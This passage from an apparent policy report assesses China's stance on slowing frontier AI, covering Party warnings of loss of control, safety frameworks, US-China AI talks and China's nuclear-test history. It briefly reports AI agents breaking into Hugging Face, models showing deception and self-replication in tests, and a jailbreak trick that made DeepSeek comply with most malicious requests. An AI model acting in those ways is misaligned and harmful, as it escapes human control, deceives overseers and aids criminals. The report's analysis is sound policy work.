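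The paper's editors must have thought this acceptable for Party members to read, but no official put his name to it. China Daily published an English version a month later, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. Zeng also said that technologically advanced countries had a particular duty not to develop superintelligence blindly while there were no rules, and his interviewer complained that some developed countries were pushing ahead at full speed. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that America should be the one to slow down.

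### From the Third Plenum to "recursive self-improvement"

The most binding warning, and the shortest, came from the Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that usually sets the direction of economic reform. Its decision, which Xi and other Politburo members drafted, called for an "AI security oversight system", in the translation used by The Wire China. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase can cover anything from a rogue model to a leaked database. It appears in a passage on public safety, near items on food, medicines and biological hazards.

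Officials have to act on a Central Committee decision, but this one left them free to decide what to oversee. The rules they have made since are mostly about how AI affects its users. In the CAC's magazine, science minister Yin Hejun asked for equal emphasis on development and governance, but he also called development "the greatest security" and warned against governing AI so badly that innovation suffers.

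At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi went further than the plenum had. He called both the opportunities and the risks unprecedented, and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Fifteen months later, Zhong repeated the list almost word for word, as systems that countries still had to build.

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 was partly for foreigners. According to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), he said that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI. But officials at home took the speech up too. Xi had asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and a Party journal in Jiangsu province invited scholars to answer. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (Tang, 2026), the dean of international studies at Peking University writes that AI already reasons more rigorously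 than the best human brain. He expects people's relations with it to be complicated and dangerous for as long as people go on deceiving and attacking one another. He advises learning to live with AI rather than fixing its course in advance. A speech by Xi can evidently prompt discussion of such questions all over the country without producing a rule.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is more technical. A national committee for cybersecurity standards writes it under the CAC's guidance. The first edition, in September 2024, already listed the danger that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A year later, preventing loss of control became one of the framework's principles. The edition of 14 September 2026 said that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which had alarmed Amodei two days earlier. It also said that whether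 the speed and direction of progress might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance", as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported.

Over three editions of the framework, the drafters went from describing loss of control as a distant possibility to describing it as a trend they could already see. Specialists working for the internet regulator clearly understand the danger. But companies can ignore the framework, and China's standards experts left loss of control out of the national standard for testing chatbots, where companies would have had to deal with it.

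The Chinese state spends most of its AI money on growing the industry. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, as well as state-backed laboratories and pilot zones in cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen. No public programme for AI safety in China is known to approach the fund's size.

### What the security ministry fears

The day before the 2026 framework appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power and to political stability, according to The News International (*China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact*, 2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, The Straits Times, 2026). Puel likewise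 treats China's AI race as inseparable from preserving the Party's control (*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, 2026).

Chen runs the country's main intelligence agency, so he can enforce his views in a way that Zeng cannot. His fear that AI could bring down the government is probably sincere, since few governments would admit such a weakness to foreigners just for show. But that fear is more a reason to control what people do with AI, which China's rules already try to do, than to slow training runs.

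The same fear can even be a reason to build more AI. On 26 November 2026, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with links to the intelligence services, complained on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that institutions were lagging behind technology. He wanted faster legislation on AI and told leaders to prepare for the worst, as Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported. The dangers he named were mostly deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms. His main remedy was a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time, and he also wanted China to depend less on foreign technology. A government that followed this advice would want better models and more chips of its own.

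### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might improve itself so fast that people could no longer keep up. According to the article, AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026).

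*Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee and often prints Xi's speeches, so its editors do not discuss human survival lightly. The article is hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners because they write mainly for Party members, although it came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

The article may still change nothing. jacquesthibs points out that it does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, not as a shift in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. These points don't contradict Sheehan's assessment, which was about how strong the language was.

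Five months earlier, *Qiushi*'s sister magazine, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, had published almost the opposite view. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei writes that AI is a tool of production, not a mysterious "digital life". He thinks panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes, and he wants China to use its cheap electricity, factories and data to develop AI that foreigners can't cut off.

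OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two articles. Zhong used the attack to argue that loss of control was a real risk, no longer science fiction, and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. So the attack may have made the Party's writers take the danger more seriously. But Zhong blamed the attack on American neglect of safety, and wrote that the answer was by no means to refuse to develop AI.

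In late November, ten days after the *Qiushi* article, the state press was still telling readers that China had no need to panic. An opinion article in The New York Times had predicted that China would become alarmed by AI and clamp down on its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, published in Global Times, dismissed this as fiction and contrasted China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to slow AI "arbitrarily". A Party newspaper would hardly have mocked the idea if the leadership had been preparing the country for a slowdown.

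Chinese companies do not seem to have read the article as an order either. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These companies are openly working towards something that the September framework and the *Qiushi* article both describe as dangerous, and no Chinese regulator is known to have objected.

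### What Chinese laboratories do about safety

In February 2025 leading scientists and policy specialists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, with government support, alongside a summit in Paris. They proposed international cooperation against substantial AI risks, according to The Wire China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. The association links existing universities and laboratories. It had no testing role at home comparable to that of Britain's institute, which tests frontier models before their release.

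In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance close to the industry ministry. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be open about what the models could and could not do. None named a capability at which it would stop. A company that broke its commitments would risk some embarrassment and perhaps the ministry's displeasure, which is a much weaker penalty than a fine.

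Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has two kinds of threshold for each danger. A yellow line gives early warning that a model is acquiring a dangerous ability, and a red line marks an unacceptable level of risk. Developers can release a model normally if it is below the yellow line, but they need stronger safeguards and a more limited release if it is between the lines. If it is past the red line, they should suspend release, development or both. No Chinese regulation contains a commitment of this kind.

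The laboratory published tests of recent Chinese and American models against these lines. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and some reasoning models crossed the ones for deception and copying themselves. None reached the yellow lines for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The testers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. In a new edition in February 2026, they looked more closely at five of the dangers, including uncontrolled AI research.

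Other Chinese scientists have published more alarming results. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had made a working copy of itself in 90 per cent of trials, and a Llama model from the American company Meta in 50 per cent. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to replicate, so the experiment showed that the models could copy themselves, but not that they would do so unprompted. The paper also showed that Chinese scientists were free to publish bad news about a Chinese model.

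This work would matter more for a Western slowdown if it bound China's leading companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not known to have adopted the Shanghai framework, so they may not have promised to stop if a model crosses one of the framework's red lines.

Outside graders give Chinese companies low marks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. Two American companies, xAI and Meta, also got a D, so nationality alone doesn't explain the low grades. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both failed in July, and may have improved partly by publishing more. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its method favours companies that write long public policies. Chinese companies have less reason to write them because the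 state sets many of the rules.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested several models with a common trick for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The American government wanted its country's models to win customers, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. DeepSeek had trained a model that could satisfy Chinese censors but would still help criminals. Its newer models may refuse more such requests.

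### What Chinese researchers and the public think

Many well-known Chinese scientists are worried about AI. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Andrew Yao, China's most famous computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a statement with Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio. They warned that within a year people with limited technical skill might have some of the hacking power of a state, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng told a forum in Beijing that July that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them to extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

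Some of these ideas reach the people who write standards. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on risk in an age of superintelligence, had advisers from universities, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. But the scientists who sign statements chose to do so, so their views don't show what the typical engineer at DeepSeek believes. Gao Wen, for example, puts development first.

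Few surveys have asked Chinese people about a pause. In April 2023 Zeng's Center for Long-term AI asked 566 people about an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. About 27 per cent supported the pause. More than 90 per cent wanted every large model used in public services to have a framework for ethics, safety and governance. The respondents were probably more interested in AI than most people, and they answered before AI systems could do much on their own. Still, far more of them supported rules than a pause, and the government's policy is also to regulate AI rather than stop it.

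In the spring of 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed with a broader statement: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." In China 83 per cent agreed, against 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. The statement is also about everyday products, so someone who agrees with it could still fear superintelligence. Chinese leaders face little public pressure to slow AI down, though they could probably tighten safety rules without losing much support.

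### Real concern or diplomatic positioning?

The official warnings have two main explanations, which lead to different predictions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that China is taking meaningful steps on safety and is eager to cooperate. The other explanation is that Beijing talks about safety to gain a say in global rules, please developing countries and pressure Washington, while Chinese companies carry on as before.

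| | Real concern | Diplomatic positioning |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Chinese officials as well as foreigners | Mostly foreigners |
| Timing | Warnings continue when no summit is near | Warnings cluster before summits |
| Blame | Chinese models are dangerous too | The danger comes from America |
| Rules at home | Tests or limits for frontier models, even at some cost | Nothing that slows Chinese developers |

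*Qiushi* and the Party School's newspaper write for officials, so warnings published there are more likely to reflect real concern. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2026 framework appeared ten days before Xi's September summit with Trump, but its earlier editions also came out in September, and *Qiushi* always publishes on the 1st and 16th of the month. The evidence on blame is mixed, since Zhong faults America while the Shanghai laboratory tests both Chinese and American models.

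China's lack of rules at home is the best evidence that its warnings are diplomatic positioning, but a government that feared AI and preferred a joint halt would also carry on for as long as it expected America to. Beijing's failure to limit training while American companies raced ahead is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if they stopped.

Some measures would barely slow China in the race, and a worried government would have reason to take them now whatever America did. The CAC could add a test for loss of control to the national standard, with a pass mark, as it has already done for political answers. It could also require companies to report dangerous behaviour in models they use only internally. Either step would delay developers by days or weeks and help Beijing detect the dangers it feared. As of early December 2026, Beijing was not known to have taken either.

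## What limits on AI has China accepted or refused in international talks?

As of early December 2026, the Chinese government had signed no known international text that limits how fast AI may develop or how capable it may become. It had signed many other international texts on AI, which mostly set out principles or promise cooperation. Such promises could commit Beijing more firmly than an article in *Qiushi*, because foreign governments can complain if they can tell that it has broken them.

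| Text | China's position | What it asks for | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Responsible military use of AI | No |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Wrote it | Broad principles, including human control | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Joint study of serious AI risks | Only whether countries take part |
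| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Safe civilian AI that helps development | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Work towards thresholds for severe risks | Perhaps, once governments had set the thresholds |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Proposed it | Help for poorer countries | Partly, from funding and training |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Human responsibility for military AI | Hardly |
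| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Hardly |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Open, inclusive and safe AI | No |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Practical steps on military AI | Hardly |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Voluntary cooperation on the benefits of AI | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Signed | Membership of a new international body | Membership, but not conduct |
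| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Warnings about serious AI incidents | Only if the incident came to light anyway |

Only the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization is a treaty. The rest are political statements, and no country can take another to court for ignoring them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study such risks together but made no commitment to hold back any model. The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of that agreement, at least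 partly because Britain had limited the session to like-minded countries.

The summit in Seoul the following May came closer to a limit on capability. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Chinese officials took part but did not sign, and Beijing gave no public reason. It may have disliked the thresholds or resented the format, since the leaders' session had included only the G7 countries and a few of their partners.

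The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government. In Seoul, it and 15 other companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them. MiniMax, another Chinese company, signed later. On paper, this limits capability, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The companies were due to publish them by February 2025, and Zhipu was not among those that did.

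At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement set no limits on AI, so signing it required little of China, though it made China look more cooperative than the other two. A year later, both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI.

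### The UN and a new organisation in Shanghai

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023. It calls on developers to keep AI under human control at all times and on governments to test systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", by which Beijing chiefly means US export controls on chips. The United States is therefore the only country the initiative clearly calls on to change its conduct, and lifting those controls would give China more computing power.

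Beijing wants the UN to lead on AI rules. In March 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution in the General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States backed a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote, and both leave out military uses. In August 2025 the Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, neither of which can impose restrictions.

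China has since founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN in which each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances, according to *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (Pandaily, 2025). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No major Western democracy joined. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty.

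WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet countries. The members also want AI to be safe and fair. None of these functions would stop a member from training a larger model or require it to admit inspectors. Shared standards could still shape how companies build and sell AI, and the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) considers it "no small feat" to become the world's norm-setter in the field.

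The World AI Conference opened in the same city the day after the signing. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) begins by calling innovation the core driving force of AI, then asks for AI throughout industry and the home, more open-source software and freer use of data. It also mentions technology ethics and balancing development with security. Many of WAICO's members have hardly any frontier AI to slow down and want more of the technology. Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). If China agreed with Washington to restrict AI, it would have to explain this to countries it has promised to help.

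### Military AI and the ban on almost nothing

Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and other countries have hosted meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. In The Hague, China endorsed the first text, a general call for responsible use. It did not endorse the more detailed blueprint that about 60 countries backed in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, signed its text, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

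In April 2018, China told a UN meeting in Geneva that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. China seemed to want more restraint than most large military powers, but its proposed ban would still have let countries develop and build these weapons. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese armed forces, pointed out that on the same day China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

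China's definition of such weapons narrows the ban much further. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five basic characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any stage of its use;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

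If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, an off switch is enough to exempt it. A drone that finds and destroys radars on its own would remain legal if an officer could call it back. So would one that attacks only tanks, because it does not kill indiscriminately. A weapon with all five characteristics would be as dangerous to its owners as to the enemy, and few commanders would want one. In 2022 China still used the five characteristics to define "unacceptable" weapons, and proposed that countries regulate the rest, which it called "acceptable". It abstained when the General Assembly voted in 2023 and 2024 for more work on autonomous weapons. The United States has not supported a treaty banning them either.

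A limit on frontier AI could be just as ineffective. If governments banned recursive self-improvement only when no human was involved, a laboratory could comply by having an engineer approve each step. Gao Wen's proposal to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals would have the same problem.

Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement quoted in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. The United States, Britain and France had already made such a promise about nuclear weapons in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same in May 2024.

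So China matched a Western limit on AI, but about two years late and only in words. It probably gave up very little, since no Chinese leader is known to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, and a general who had three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would still count as a human in control. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that hardly any further cooperation had followed the promise.

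### The scientists' red lines

Chinese scientists have agreed to much stricter limits than their government has. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a statement with five red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
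- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The ban on self-improvement would limit the pace of AI most directly, because it also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability. At later meetings, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies (Venice, 2024) and to set red lines that others could verify (Shanghai, 2025).

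Several of the Chinese signatories have standing with the Chinese government. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi wrote him a letter of praise in June 2024. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is a counsellor to the State Council and has chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. They can get their views to officials, but they cannot commit the government, which has not adopted their list.

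Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further in October 2025, when they signed a call by the Future of Life Institute to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would limit how capable AI may become, but neither Beijing nor Washington has adopted it.

Some of these scientists also recognise that red lines would be hard to apply. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Xue warned that even the top developers might not realise beforehand that a model was about to exceed its limits, Kanchwala reported. An agreement that took effect only when a model crossed a red line might therefore come too late, whereas a limit on computing power would apply before training began. China has not publicly proposed either kind of agreement.

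### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York the week of Xi's September visit. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted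 the same.

Xi described China's position differently. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese readout, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, but he did not suggest slowing its development. He also wanted each country to develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other, which sounds like a complaint about chip controls.

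Two days later the governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

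Trump ruled out a slowdown on the same day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said he was not looking to open up American AI to China. Verifying a joint slowdown would probably require each side to show the other something of its data centres or training runs. In September, then, Trump rather than Xi publicly refused both a slowdown and the openness needed to verify it.

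Bessent gave a fuller agenda at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, promised more cooperation in trade, science and culture at the same dinner, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports, but the article doesn't mention him discussing model testing. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list Bessent's topics either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

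Even a working incident channel would do little to limit AI. It is meant to keep governments from mistaking a technical accident for an attack. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. A government that wanted to hide an incident could stay silent. But officials who reported accidents to each other honestly for a few years might trust each other more if they later discussed limits.

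### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) includes only one sentence on AI in its account of Xi's remarks. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The clause on human control repeats the Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative word for word. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan, for relations as a whole rather than for AI specifically.

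The Americans described a good deal more:

| Date | Speaker | What he said the leaders had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Trump, to NBC | Some limits on AI would be good, at least at a minimum |
| 19 November | Trump, to Fox News | Both want to regulate AI for safety |
| 20 November | Trump, at the White House | "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" |
| 20 November | Bessent, to CNBC | No major military operation without a human involved |

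*APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reported that when NBC asked what the minimum would be, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the White House had not released its own account of the meeting as of 20 November.

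The Chinese readout mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. Such readouts are short and leave out much of what leaders discuss, so the omission doesn't prove that Trump invented them. Xi may have agreed to something vague that his officials did not want to put in writing. Chinese state media did not dispute Trump's remark. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, which is weaker than saying that Xi had agreed to them. It also quoted Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A Chinese official who shared that suspicion would be wary of guardrails that made the American lead permanent.

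The military understanding would go beyond the 2024 statement, which promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent called it one of the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But his description would allow an officer to launch a thousand autonomous drones, and China's position on autonomous weapons already allows systems that people can switch off. Beijing could therefore confirm the understanding without changing any of its known plans. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, so he does not seem to see the understanding as a step towards a slowdown.

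The dialogue was supposed to take place in November. United Daily News' *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* (2026) lists Bessent and He Lifeng among those present at the leaders' talks in Shenzhen, but the two do not appear to have held a separate session on AI. In early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear. Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked AI strategy institute, told the Hong Kong forum that the two sides should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But Trump's party had lost control of both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver on any promises.

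## When rivals limited their weapons, did China do the same?

The United States, the Soviet Union and other powers have several times given up a weapon, or a way of testing one, while China was still free to continue. China's actions in those years are stronger evidence than its statements in talks, because stopping would often have required some sacrifice. But there are fewer than ten such cases, and their circumstances differ widely.

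### Nuclear tests

In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. China was a year away from its first test and called the treaty a fraud. It tested above ground until October 1980 and did not promise to stop until 1986.

In the 1990s the nuclear powers stopped testing underground too, and China was again the last.

| Country | Moratorium began | Last test | Total tests |
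|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | October 1991 | October 1990 | 715 |
| France | April 1992, but tests resumed in September 1995 | January 1996 | 210 |
| United States | October 1992 | September 1992 | 1,030 |
| Britain | October 1992 | November 1991 | 45 |
| China | July 1996 | July 1996 | 45 |

Britain tested its bombs in Nevada, so the American moratorium stopped its tests as well.

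China carried out nine nuclear tests after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced his moratorium, testing about twice as often as it had in the 1980s. China also had more to learn from each test than a country that had already carried out a thousand. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the tests of the 1990s helped China develop the warhead now on its DF-31 intercontinental missiles.

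China also had a deadline. In October 1993 it said it would stop testing nuclear weapons once a comprehensive ban took effect, and that it wanted the treaty finished by 1996. It was probably rushing to complete its warheads before the ban rather than trying to match its rivals, since a few more tests could not have closed the gap with arsenals many times the size of its own.

In June 1996 China announced that it would test once more, "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons", and then stop. It had just dropped its demand that the test-ban treaty allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions, The Independent reported. The final test, on 29 July, had a yield of 1 to 5 kilotons, compared with 20 to 80 for the June test, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. China's moratorium began the next day.

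*Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation* (Sha, 1996) gave negotiators in Geneva the Chinese government's statement on its moratorium on nuclear testing. In it, the government described the moratorium as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons and did not credit the American or Russian moratoria. It also asked the larger powers to cut their arsenals drastically, promise never to use nuclear weapons first, bring home those based abroad and give up missile defences that upset the strategic balance. China stopped testing without getting any of these things.

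*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a paper published by Stanford University, gives two other motives. China wanted to convince other countries that it would sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on time, and to show that it was adapting to a global trend towards cooperation and nuclear cuts. Testing had also begun to cost China money, as Japan, then a major donor, froze most of its grant aid to China in 1995 because of the tests.

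Even then China bargained hard over the treaty's text. Poole (1996), in *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*, reported that on the day of China's last test, negotiators still had no draft that China and India would accept. Beijing feared that Washington would use its satellites and spies to demand inspections of Chinese sites. In August the negotiators agreed that an inspection would need 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member council, instead of a simple majority. China signed on 24 September, immediately after the United States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

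Nearly four years of American restraint did not persuade China to stop testing nuclear weapons. It stopped when it had finished its main tests and a treaty was about to bind all five declared nuclear powers. The earlier moratoria may have helped indirectly, since a treaty would have been very unlikely if the United States and Russia had kept testing.

China and the United States have never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. Beijing seems to be waiting for Washington to ratify it first. Both governments say they observe their own moratoria on nuclear testing.

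American officials doubt that China has really stopped testing nuclear weapons. In February 2026 an undersecretary of state accused it of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the test-ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. American and Chinese officials have since discussed the matter confidentially in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and Washington has proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments, according to Kommersant's Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October that the two governments were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Since they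 can disagree even about explosions that seismic instruments can detect, they would probably find it harder to agree on what happens inside a data centre.

### Intermediate-range missiles

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The treaty did not bind China, and the two superpowers had not asked it to join.

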